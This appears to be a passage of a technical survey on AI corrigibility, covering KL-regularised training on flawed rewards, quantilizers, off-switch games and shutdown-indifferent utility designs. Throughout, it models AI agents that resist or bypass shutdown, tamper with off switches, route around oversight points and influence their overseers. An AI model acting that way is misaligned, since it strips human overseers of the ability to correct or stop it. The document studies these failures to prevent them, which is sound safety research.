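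Proxy rewards that designers write themselves fail in a similar way. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true one over the states and actions that a base policy visits. In a traffic simulator, average speed tracks commuting time well as long as the cars drive as people do. When the researchers trained controllers to maximise speed, the correlation broke down and commuting times became worse than under the base policy. They found the same pattern in simulations of pandemic control and blood-glucose regulation, and in RLHF. They also object to theories that assume a limit on the proxy's error in every state, because in many realistic cases the error can be arbitrarily large in states that the base policy rarely visits.

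### How training amplifies a rare error

The penalised objective has an exact solution. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one run to another must gain nothing, so R(x) − β ln(π(x)/π₀(x)) must be the same for every run. Rearranging gives

π(x) ∝ π₀(x) exp(R(x)/β).

This rule matches the one Xu's entropy bonus produces, except that it starts from the trusted model instead of a uniform choice. Each extra β of reward multiplies a run's relative probability by e, or about 2.7.

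As an example of a rare error, suppose the true reward is 0 for a run in which the agent accepts shutdown and −1 for one in which it resists. The reward model correctly gives 0 to the first kind of run but gives +1 to the second, an error of 2. Since the trusted model resists once in a million runs, the average error over its runs is 0.000002.

| Penalty β | Probability of resisting after training | KL divergence from the trusted model |
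|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.015% | 0.0006 nats |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 0.19 nats |
| 0.07 | 62% | 7.8 nats |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 13.8 nats |

At β = 0.1, resistance has become more than 20,000 times as common, though the divergence is only 0.19 nats. Halving the penalty to β = 0.05 takes the agent from mostly safe to almost never safe.

This example adapts one from Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*. They bound the loss from training on a wrong reward, measured by the penalised objective under the true reward, by

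(1/2β) × (coverage factor) × (variance of the reward error on the labelled runs).

The coverage factor is the largest ratio between a run's probability after training and its probability of being among the labelled runs. The maximum is taken over all runs and over all rewards on the straight line between the wrong reward and the true one. If the developers label runs of the trusted model, the variance at β = 0.1 is 0.000004, but the coverage factor is about 21,600. The bound is then 0.43, and the actual loss is 0.04.

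Extra labels help only if they cover runs that the reward model overrates. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a setting with K different bad outputs that together have probability ε under the trusted model. Finding them all by labelling the trusted model's outputs takes on the order of (K/ε) ln K labels. Their alternative, envelope sampling, starts from the model trained on the current, faulty reward and gives extra weight to its rarer outputs. It needs on the order of K ln K labels, and no other method does better by more than a constant factor.

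The researchers tested this on trivia questions where the user first gave a wrong answer and an AI judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model's error rate rose from 3.1% to 37.7% after optimisation against the judge. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the model's own typical answers left the error rate above 33%, while using 256 labels from envelope sampling reduced it to 2.1%. Because the researchers had told the judge to favour agreement and computed the optimised model from the formula instead of training it, the experiment checks the theory more than it tests RLHF.

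In a second experiment, the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model that wrote clinical notes. An AI auditor scored the notes for completeness, which rewarded invented vital signs. Before training, 1.6% of the model's notes contained three or more invented signs. After training against an auditor corrected with eight typical notes, 19.8% did. When the eight notes came from envelope sampling instead, 1.0% did. Another AI model supplied the correct scores in place of physicians.

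For shutdown, this implies that people should judge the runs that the reward model would promote, including ones the trusted model almost never produces. If resistance occurs once in a million ordinary runs, a sample of a thousand has only a 0.1% chance of including a case.

### What a KL budget allows

Developers could also ignore the reward and use only the limit on drift to calculate an upper bound on the new model's probability of resisting shutdown. Let q be that probability, p the trusted model's probability of resisting shutdown, and K the largest KL divergence that the developers permit.

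1. Divide all possible runs into those that resist and those that accept.
2. Within the first group, the new model's probabilities add up to q and the trusted model's to p. The group's contribution to the divergence is smallest when every run in it has grown by the same factor, q/p. It is then q ln(q/p).
3. By the same reasoning, the second group contributes at least (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).
4. The two contributions together cannot exceed the budget, so

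q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ K.

A model meets the limit exactly if it raises the probability of every run in which it resists shutdown by the same factor, and lowers the probability of all other runs by the same factor. So no better guarantee is possible without further information.

With p at one in a million, about 1.06 nats are enough for q to reach 10%, and 6.2 nats are enough for 50%. So little is needed for 10% because the first term is weighted by how often the run occurs. A run made 100,000 times as likely contributes ln 100,000, or 11.5 nats, when it occurs, but that is only a tenth of the time, so it adds 1.15 nats to the average.

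Safety is still continuous in the divergence, since q approaches p as K shrinks to zero. But keeping q below one in 10,000 requires a very small budget K, about 0.00036 nats.

The budget also has to cover the whole run. A divergence of 6.2 nats over 1,000 tokens averages only 0.0062 nats per token, which could look negligible on a training chart, but one early decision, such as disabling the off switch, can account for nearly all of the total.

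### Capping the likelihood ratio

A stricter rule limits how much more likely training can make any single run. If training can't multiply any run's probability by more than 100, the chance of resisting shutdown can rise from one in a million to at most one in 10,000, however badly the reward model overrates resistance.

Quantilizers obey such a rule. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed them as a replacement for agents that maximise a reward. A quantilizer ranks the actions of a trusted distribution by expected utility and picks at random from, say, the top 1%. Each action in that group becomes 100 times as likely as before, and the probability of all others drops to zero. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports Taylor's proof that the expected harm from such an agent is at most 100 times that from the trusted distribution, and that no other strategy with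 the same limit on harm achieves higher expected utility. The KL divergence of this quantilizer is ln 100, about 4.6 nats. With the same KL budget but no cap on the ratio, q could reach 38%.

Best-of-n, a common method with a similar property, draws n answers from the trusted model and returns the one with the highest score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a proof that its KL divergence from the trusted model is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 3.6 nats for n = 100. The likelihood ratio is more informative here. The method can select an answer that resists shutdown only if at least one of the 100 draws does, so the probability of resistance is at most 100 times p.

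Rényi divergences of order α > 1 lie between the KL average and the cap. They give more weight to large likelihood ratios as α rises. At α = 1 the Rényi divergence equals the KL divergence, and as α goes to infinity it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio. The table shows how much of each divergence is needed to raise the probability of resistance from one in a million.

| Probability of resisting | KL divergence (nats) | Rényi divergence of order 2 (nats) | Log of the largest ratio (nats) |
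|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.00036 | 0.0098 | 4.6 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| 10% | 1.06 | 9.2 | 11.5 |
| 50% | 6.2 | 12.4 | 13.1 |

Order 2 is closely related to the chi-squared divergence, χ², which is the average squared likelihood ratio under the trusted model, minus 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average reward error over the new model's runs is at most √(1 + χ²) times the root-mean-square error over the trusted model's runs. If the root-mean-square error is 0.01 and χ² is 99, the average error after training is at most 0.1. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses a bound of this kind to argue for χ² penalties in RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend χ² penalties, based on their definition of a proxy. They recommend measuring divergence over the states and actions an agent visits instead of its choices in each state, because one unusual choice can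 lead to a very different future. In their experiments, penalising χ² over visited states often gave higher true reward than penalising KL, and the results depended less on the exact size of the penalty.

A cap limits good plans as well as bad ones. If the trusted model would produce an excellent plan once in a million runs, a 100-fold cap prevents the agent from producing it more often than once in 10,000. Repeated use also weakens the guarantee. If an agent picks from the top 1% at each of three successive steps, a sequence of three choices can become 100³, or a million, times as likely, so a one-in-a-million sequence can become certain. Taylor acknowledged that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The agent would have to choose among complete plans to keep the original guarantee.

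*When to use quantilization* adds that the method has the best guarantee only if the effects that the stated reward leaves out are harmful or neutral, and the trusted distribution seldom causes them. If those effects could be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only exact imitation of the trusted distribution guarantees anything. Imitation is also preferable when the stated reward hardly distinguishes between actions, because the method then adds risk for little gain. Shutdown seems to fit the method's assumptions fairly well, because the main worry is a harm that the trusted model seldom causes.

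### When the trusted model is only an imitation

All these limits depend on p, the trusted model's chance of resisting shutdown. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers usually trust the people whose behaviour a model learned to imitate, and that the model is only an approximation of them. It might give a small chance to actions those people would never take, because it hasn't seen enough to rule them out.

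KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so the new model and the people can both have a small divergence from the imitator while the new model's divergence from the people is large. Suppose the people never resist shutdown, while the imitator and the new model each do so once in a million runs. The new model's divergence from the imitator is then zero, and the people's divergence from the imitator is about 0.000001 nats. But the new model's divergence from the people is infinite, because it sometimes resists shutdown.

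Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the people it imitates and gives simpler ones more weight. Each extra bit in the shortest program for a hypothesis halves its initial weight. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Take any hypothesis about how the people behave, and choose an event that has never happened.
2. Build a second hypothesis that makes the same predictions until the event occurs, and from then on predicts actions that earn nearly the highest possible reward.
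3. No data so far can tell the two apart. If the second takes Δ more bits to describe, it keeps at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first.
4. When the event occurs, the agent can therefore switch to near-maximal reward at a KL cost of about Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, over the rest of its life.

More training data barely raises this penalty. The added data only rules out events that have already happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

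The theorem is a threat to shutdown only if nearly maximal reward requires resisting it. Cohen and colleagues argue that this is plausible for a capable agent that could take control of its own reward. The switch might also require substantial drift. If Δ were 20 bits, the switch would have a probability of about one in a million and would use 13.9 nats of the allowed drift. With a more realistic description of 300 bits, it would use 208 nats, which a tight limit would rule out. But an agent that switched in only one run in ten would use about a tenth of that, some 20 nats.

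Their experiments used a budget of that size. Mixtral, an open language model, played both a teacher and a student. Training rewarded the teacher according to how positive a sentiment model rated the student's replies, and a special architecture kept the teacher's total divergence from the original model within 10 or 20 nats per conversation of up to 256 tokens. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, at 0.5 out of 1. The teacher's first few empty messages used most of the allowed divergence. Later ones added almost none, because by then the original model also predicted empty messages. With 10 nats, the teacher did this only part of the time.

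GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts and chose the original model over the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time and over the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time. In longer conversations with the same limit on total divergence, the silences did not become less frequent, and at 20 nats they became more frequent, even though the average divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues recommend that developers track total divergence.

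The experiment supports the idea that an agent can use some of its allowed drift to switch to a simple pattern, then follow that pattern with little further drift. It did not test whether reward-maximising plans are simple in general, as the paper acknowledges, and it did not involve shutdown or a new kind of event. It covered only a few training runs, and the researchers discarded one 10-nat agent because it had not learned to earn much reward.

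Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the people it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis assigns. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a person for help. If the true description of the people is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than they do. A KL limit relative to this imitator is therefore at least as strict as one relative to the people. Nobody yet knows how to compute this imitator for a real language model, and the agent might ask for help very often early on.

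### Rewards with extreme values

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines whether a KL limit at least ensures that training is useful. It treats the learned reward as true utility plus an error. The answer depends on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. A tail is heavy if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose the trusted model's reward has a heavy tail, so that a run scores above t with probability 1/t³. Raising this probability to 1/t adds at least about 1 to the average reward. The KL divergence from the trusted model is then about 0.013 nats for t = 1,000 and below 0.00003 nats for t = 1,000,000. With a light tail, where the probability is e^−t, the same gain requires a divergence of about 1 nat at either value of t. Kwa and colleagues prove that under any heavy-tailed reward, some policy achieves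 an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small divergence. If the heavy tail comes from the error in the reward and true utility has a light tail, these policies are no more useful than the trusted model in the limit. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target.

"Catastrophic" here means that a huge reward brings no benefit, not that safety collapses. A policy within 0.013 nats of the trusted model can resist shutdown in at most about 0.2% of runs. This is 2,000 times the trusted model's rate, but almost all of its behaviour is unchanged. The theorem shows only that policies with huge reward and no benefit exist, and Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to produce other policies.

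They then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, using 30,000 random texts and 16,000 texts written by a language model. The reward distributions appeared mostly light-tailed. A search for high-scoring strings of tokens also found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best string in 1% of runs would have raised the average reward by only about 0.03 while adding 13 nats of drift. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, and more recent reward models may behave differently.

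Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, agree with the diagnosis and use a different penalty. They prove that, for a broad class of heavy tails, limiting the Rényi divergence of order above 1 keeps the gain in learned reward finite. In their experiments, which included artificial heavy tails and deliberate attacks on the reward model, higher orders reduced extreme scores and kept the learned reward closer to the reference reward.

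Capping the reward rules out infinite gains but does not fully solve the problem. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) considers rewards between 0 and 1 and argues that the outcome still depends on how many of the trusted model's answers score near the maximum, because rare, extreme scores can dominate the selection. In the shutdown example above, the learned reward was always 0 or +1, yet resistance still became nearly certain once the penalty was weak enough.

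*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes four ways true reward can change as optimisation gets stronger. It can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. If it rises and then falls, the best optimisation strength is where true reward peaks, which developers can find only by measuring true reward. Average true reward may also keep rising while resistance to shutdown becomes more common, if resistance is still too rare to affect the average much.

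### What the KL penalty still achieves

The penalty limits the effect of reward errors that are small on every run. If the reward model is wrong by at most η on any run, and the penalty has weight β, then training on the reward model instead of the true reward changes each run's probability by at most a factor of exp(2η/β). With β = 0.1 and η = 0.05, that factor is about 2.7, so an agent that would have resisted shutdown once in a million runs does so at most about 2.7 times in a million. Without the penalty, even a tiny error could determine which of two behaviors with equal true reward the agent learns.

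Kwa and colleagues also prove a positive result for errors that have light tails and are independent of true utility. The factor exp(R/β) then splits into one part for the error and one for utility, so training favours useful runs just as it would without the error. If true utility has no upper bound, it grows without limit as the penalty weakens. They doubt that real errors are independent. Errors about shutdown probably are not, since the danger is a reward model that overrates specifically the runs in which the agent resists.

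A KL limit also gives strong protection against behaviour that the trusted model makes extraordinarily unlikely. The limit on q implies that

q ≤ (K + ln 2)/ln(1/p).

Kwa and colleagues found a string of tokens with a log-probability of about −1,340. A budget of 10 nats allows a model to produce that string at most 0.8% of the time. Resisting shutdown is probably much more likely than one particular nonsense string, because an agent can resist in many ways.

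No finite budget allows anything the trusted model would never do. Language models give every token some probability, however, so for them p is never exactly zero. Cohen and colleagues contrast this budget with a limit on total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any set of outcomes. A limit of 0.1 would let an outcome's probability go from 0% to 10%. They prove that, under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the learned reward, even if the starting policy is perfectly trustworthy.

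*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) disputes that the KL penalty is needed. It describes further training that makes a reward model underrate answers unlike those its training data covers well. The penalty greatly improved results with an ordinary reward model, but models trained with the pessimistic one did better without it. Without the penalty, keeping an agent willing to accept shutdown would depend more on the reward model, which would have to give resistance low scores even in situations where nobody has collected examples of it.

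## An agent that defers because it is unsure what people want

In the cases so far, an error in the reward has only made an agent less likely to accept shutdown. But an agent that is trying to help someone, and knows it may have misjudged what that person wants, can treat an order to stop as evidence that it is wrong. Its doubt then gives it a reason to accept shutdown. How much doubt does it need, and what happens if its beliefs are slightly wrong?

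### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled an agent that is considering a single action, worth U to a person. The person knows U, while the agent has only a probability distribution over it. The agent wants U to be as high as possible and has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass the off switch, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
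- It can wait. The person then either allows the action, which is worth U, or switches the agent off, which is worth 0.

Accepting shutdown here means waiting. If the person always decides correctly, the action goes ahead only when U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. That beats acting by the average harm the person prevents, and beats switching off by the average benefit the person lets through. The gain over the better of the two is therefore

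Δ = min{E[max(−U, 0)], E[max(U, 0)]}.

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is nearly sure which.

The argument works only if the person's choice depends on U. If the switch went off at random, the value of waiting would be an average of the values of acting and switching off, which can't exceed the higher of the two.

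### How much error deference tolerates

Suppose the agent believes that the action is worth +1 with probability 0.99 and −1 with probability 0.01. Acting is worth 0.98. Waiting is worth 0.99, because the person blocks the action in the one case in 100 where it does harm. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth

0.99(1 − e) − 0.01e = 0.99 − e,

so an error rate above 1% ends deference. More generally, if the agent thinks the action is harmful with probability q, below one half, it waits only if e is less than q. It defers to people only while it expects them to be wrong less often than it would be.

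| Agent's probability of harm | Value of acting | Value of waiting, if the person never errs | Error rate that ends deference | The same, if harm costs 10 instead of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 10% | 47% |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1% | 9.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.01% | 0.9998 | 0.9999 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | any error | any error |

In the last row, acting and waiting are equally good for the agent if the person never makes mistakes, but any chance of a mistake makes the agent prefer to act.

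An agent can move down this table simply by learning. If it starts at 10% and makes two observations that are each ten times as likely when the action is good, its probability of harm falls to about 0.1%. It would have waited for a person with a 1% error rate before these observations, but now it won't, even though its goal and the person are the same. The gain from waiting shrinks even faster when the agent's belief is normally distributed. If the mean is 1, halving the standard deviation from 1 to 0.5 cuts the gain from 0.083 to 0.004, and halving it again cuts the gain to 0.000002.

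AI safety researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that, even before it is certain what people want, an agent with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) explains that an agent that regards its objective as settled can only lose from being overridden, so it gains by making an override less likely. It could do this without hurting anyone, by influencing the people who control the switch.

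An agent may remain unsure what a person wants even after learning from their behavior. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers an agent that infers a person's goal from an action that would be optimal under two different goals. Suppose the action is the only best one under the true goal and one of two equally good ones under the other. An agent that initially thought both goals equally likely then becomes only two-thirds sure of the true one, however rational the person is. But the remaining doubt gives the agent a reason to defer only if the person's decision about the off switch could resolve it.

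With utilities of +1 and −1, the margin in favor of waiting is q − e, so the agent still waits if its estimates of q and e each move by less than half of this margin. If q is 1% and e is 0.5%, each estimate can move by just under a quarter of a percentage point. Errors in the size of the utilities matter much less. With the same probabilities, the agent would still wait if it overrated the benefit and underrated the harm by 0.33 each.

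An agent is sometimes right not to wait. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

### People who stop the agent too often

To model imperfect people, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that mistakes are rarer when more is at stake. Let π(U) be the probability that the person allows an action worth U, and let the agent's belief be normal with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting is then

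Δ = σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ|P(C),

where π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that the person overrules what the agent would have done alone. The second term is what overruling would cost if it were random. The first is the benefit of its not being random, which grows with the agent's doubt and with how strongly the person's choice responds to U.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped these assumptions about the shape of the agent's belief and of people's mistakes. They showed that the agent's choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average benefit if it is good, the average harm if it is bad, and the person's chance of deciding correctly in each case. The agent prefers acting to waiting when

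P(good) × P(person stops a good action) × average benefit > P(bad) × P(person stops a bad action) × average harm.

(The condition as printed contains a misprint. This version follows from their payoffs.)

Stopping good actions undermines deference much more easily than missing harmful ones. Suppose the agent that is 99% sure has a careful overseer who stops every harmful action but also 2% of good ones. Waiting is worth 0.99 × 0.98, or about 0.970, which is less than the 0.98 from acting, so the agent bypasses the switch. If the overseer is instead careless, never stopping a good action but missing half the harmful ones, waiting is worth 0.985 and the agent defers. False alarms alone end this agent's deference at a rate of just over 1%, while missed harms alone never end it unless the overseer misses all of them. This is a problem because someone in charge of a dangerous system ought to stop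 it when in doubt, which will sometimes mean stopping good actions.

These formulas use the agent's estimate of the error rate, so an agent that puts false alarms at 1.5% when the true rate is 0.5% will stop waiting for a person it should trust. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied robots that infer a person's preferences from a series of orders, and found that this sensitivity depends on how the robot learns. Misjudging how rational the person is can change the behaviour of a robot that combines the orders with its prior beliefs in the optimal way, but not of one that adopts whichever preferences make the orders most likely.

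*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objects that in Wängberg and colleagues' version, the agent never learns what the person prefers. In its own version, the person sends the agent a signal and may be unable to rank the options at all, perhaps because they have several aims.

### A sign error in the agent's reward

The proof that waiting is worthwhile assumes that the agent has the right beliefs about U. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen if it does not. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework in which an agent helps a person whose goal it must infer.)

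In Carey's example, the agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on the person's preferences. Only the person knows which. After choosing the risky action, the agent reaches a point where the person can order it to shut down, which is worth 0. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which would make the agent calculate the risky action as worth 2 or 54.

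1. The faulty agent takes the risky action whatever the person orders, because both 2 and 54 exceed 1. The orders tell it about the person's preferences, but nothing that would change its choice.
2. It ignores the shutdown order for the same reason, since both values also exceed 0.
3. In 5% of cases the sign is wrong and the true value is −50. These cases contribute −2.5 to the average result. Even if all the others earned the maximum of 2, the total would be 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6, so no way of giving orders produces a positive result.
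4. If programmers hard-code the agent to obey shutdown orders, the person can order the safe action first, and shutdown if the agent disobeys. The average result is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

Hard-coding works only while the agent has to pass through the point where the person can stop it. When Carey adds a detour around that point, the faulty agent takes it and the expected result is negative again. He also tries a simple form of utility indifference, in which the agent gets equal rewards for shutting down and carrying on. The agent then accepts shutdown if the detour would slightly reduce its reward, but takes the detour if that would slightly increase its reward.

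The sign error is a small change to the code, but it changes one reward by 104, so it is poor evidence that small errors in reward end deference. A small error in the agent's prior, its initial probabilities, can end deference more easily. If the prior gives harm a probability of 0 when it should be 1%, the agent's tolerance for human error falls from 1% to zero. Bayesian updating cannot correct this, because no evidence can raise a probability of exactly zero. Carey notes that a wrong prior causes the same problems as a wrong reward.

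### When the agent and the person know different things

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, kept the shared goal and made the person perfectly rational, but let each side see only part of the situation. If the person knows everything the agent knows, the agent can always wait without loss. Garber and colleagues built a counterexample showing that telling the person more does not always bring the agent closer to always waiting.

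An agent has some code that will delete files on a person's computer. The computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the code is of type A or type B, with all six combinations equally likely. The agent sees only the type of code, and the person sees only the version. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

| Version | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
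| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that the person sees only whether the version begins with 1 or 2. In the best joint plan, the agent always waits and the person approves only on version 2.0. This plan is worth (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

Now suppose the person can see the full version number. If the agent always waits for approval, the person does best to approve on 1.1 and 2.0, which is worth 7/6. The two can get 8/6 if the agent runs type A code without asking and waits only with type B. The person then knows that any code they are asked about is type B, so they can approve it on 1.1 and 2.0 and block it on 1.0, where it would do the most damage. Under this better plan, the agent asks half as often as it did when the person knew less.

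The change can also be abrupt. Suppose the person sees the full number with probability x and otherwise sees only the first digit. Always waiting is worth 1 + x/6, and waiting only with type B is worth 5/6 + x/2. The two are equal at x = 1/2, so a tiny increase in what the person knows around that point can end the agent's deference over type A code. Just above that point, the agent gains very little by waiting only with type B, and even at x = 1 it gains only 1/6.

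The agent in this example stays silent partly because waiting is its only way of telling the person anything. If it could report everything it saw, it could always defer. But being able to send only limited messages doesn't reliably help. Garber and colleagues construct games in which giving the agent one more possible message changes it from always waiting to almost never waiting. Reducing what the agent knows can also make it wait less.

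In all these games, bypassing the switch gives the person the best expected result by the measure that both sides maximise. Garber and colleagues reply that such a measure may leave out some of what the person cares about. They also leave open whether examples like theirs are common in practice.

### Repeated decisions and costly questions

*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) relaxes two other assumptions of the original game, that it lasts one round and that asking the person doesn't reduce the reward. In its example, the game lasts 100 rounds and the agent has two actions, the first worth −1 and the second +1. The agent proposes the first, and the person tells it to shut down. The agent learns that the first action is bad, but the second might be good and 99 rounds remain, so it stays on and proposes the second.

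A small change to the game restores deference: the person can also answer "wait", which rejects the proposal without shutting the agent down. A shutdown order then implies that no other action is worth trying either, so the agent has no reason to resist it.

Any value lost by asking makes the agent less willing to ask, just as errors do. If asking loses c, waiting is worth 0.99 − e − c in the main example, so the agent asks only if e + c is less than 0.01. The limit on errors is stricter for long plans. If a plan needs ten approvals and one wrong refusal ends it, the agent tolerates a false-alarm rate of only about 0.1% per approval.

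Freedman and Gleave think these failures may be mild, because their agents typically pause or seek more information and are unlikely to carry out the proposal that led to the shutdown order. This is somewhat reassuring when the agent's beliefs are right, but Carey's faulty agent carries on and loses 50.

### What a correct and broad prior requires

Defenders of the approach can reply that an agent with well-calibrated uncertainty would defer whenever it should. Freedman and Gleave say they would prefer an assistant that asks when it is really unsure, not before every minor action. On this view, Carey's example shows only that a badly built agent behaves badly, as one would under any method.

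A broad prior does widen the margin. Suppose the 99%-sure agent thinks there is a 5% chance that its whole model of people's preferences is wrong, in which case the action is as likely to be bad as good. The probability it assigns to harm then rises from 1% to 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 50%, or about 3.5%, and the error rate it will tolerate rises by the same amount.

Simulations by Milli and colleagues support this. Their robots inferred how much a person cared about each of ten features of an action. Robots whose models left out some of these features obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that followed every order. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more, and still eventually did better than the robot that followed every order. Designers should therefore err on the side of including too many features.

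Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent is less useful when it is more uncertain than the evidence supports, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. Designers therefore cannot simply make the agent as uncertain as possible. Its prior has to be accurate as well as broad, and checking its accuracy about rare harms requires many cases. Confirming that harm occurs in 1% of cases, to within a quarter of a percentage point, takes about 6,000 independent cases. Checking a rate of 0.1% to the same relative precision takes about 60,000.

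Carey objects that the prior must also cover mistakes nobody has thought of, so the agent would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter. Exact reasoning over all those possibilities is intractable, so designers would have to use approximations, and these would have to be free of bugs.

Milli and colleagues propose a way to detect a wrong model. The agent obeys every order for a trial period, and keeps obeying afterwards if its model would have predicted those orders badly. Carey describes a fault that this check would miss, in which the agent's software treats two different actions as one and always performs the worse one. Whenever the person orders the better action, the agent records a correct prediction. After the trial it performs the worse action indefinitely, so if the better action is shutting down, it never shuts down.

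The reply is correct about an agent whose beliefs are right, but people want an off switch largely for when something in the agent has gone wrong, which may include its beliefs. Carey prefers a small, verified shutdown module that works even if the prior and the reward are faulty, together with an agent that has some incentive to keep the module.

Several recent papers propose sources of deference other than uncertainty. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), which includes the off-switch game as a special case, the agent learns from its rewards when to ask, so its deference depends on those rewards being right. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps the uncertainty but makes the shutdown command a separate part of what the person communicates, and requires that preferences about shutdown not depend on preferences about the task.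 In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives the agent in Garber and colleagues' game separate safety objectives that outrank the task, so it waits regardless of what it or the person knows.

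## Goals designed to accept shutdown, learned with errors

Designers can also write acceptance of shutdown into the agent's goal, so that it doesn't depend on the agent's doubts about what people want. Four designs do this, and each works as intended if the agent learns the goal exactly. Training only approximates a goal, so a design's reliability depends on how much error it can tolerate. That amount can differ between obeying a shutdown order and not interfering beforehand to prevent one.

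### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong proposed adding a correcting term to the agent's utility. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) describes this term as varying so that staying on and shutting down always have the same expected utility. In the version Nate Soares and colleagues published in 2015, the agent has one utility function until somebody presses the shutdown button, then switches to another that rewards shutting down. The correcting term cancels the difference between the two in advance.

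After the shutdown button is pressed, the agent prefers to shut down by an ordinary margin, so this preference can survive ordinary errors. Before then, the agent is supposed to have no preference about whether anyone presses the button, and the slightest error can give it one. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, calls this a "knife edge".

Thorstad sets out an earlier theorem of Thornley's about when an agent will tamper with its shutdown button. The agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make it more likely. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about the outcome, not about the tampering itself. Under these assumptions, an agent that even slightly prefers the outcome without a press will reliably try to prevent one, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause one.

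Small errors need not lead to tampering if tampering itself lowers the agent's utility. Suppose that preventing a button press lowers the agent's utility by 0.1 and cuts the probability of a press from 90% to 10%. If an error leaves the agent with a preference of d for staying on, tampering gains it 0.8d before that loss, so it leaves the button alone as long as d is below 0.125. But the correcting term is the difference between two predictions, and errors in these grow with the value being predicted. If the agent's future is worth 100, a 1% error leaves a preference of 1, eight times the threshold. If tampering doesn't lower utility, any error can determine whether the agent tampers, much as Carey's indifferent agent took a detour around the off switch when the detour was worth slightly more.

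### Safety objectives that outweigh the task

Nayebi gives the agent five objectives and adds them up with weights α₁ to α₅, each smaller than the one before. This table gives example weights.

| Objective | Possible values | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference: wait for a person's approval | −1 or 1 | 8 |
| Switch access: keep the off switch working | −1 to 0 | 5 |
| Truthfulness | −1 or 1 | 4 |
| Low impact: keep other options open | −1 to 0 | 3 |
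| The task | −B to B, with B = 1 | 1 |

An agent that acts without approval instead of waiting loses 16 on deference. The most it could gain in return is 8 on truthfulness, 3 on impact and 2 on the task, so it is at least 3 worse off. This is the first of three margins:

- Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅ = 3, for waiting instead of acting or switching itself off.
- Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅ = 3, for telling the truth.
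- Δ₃ = −c_min α₄ − 2Bα₅ = 1, for avoiding unnecessary impact. (Here c_min = −1, meaning that any unnecessary impact incurs the full penalty.)

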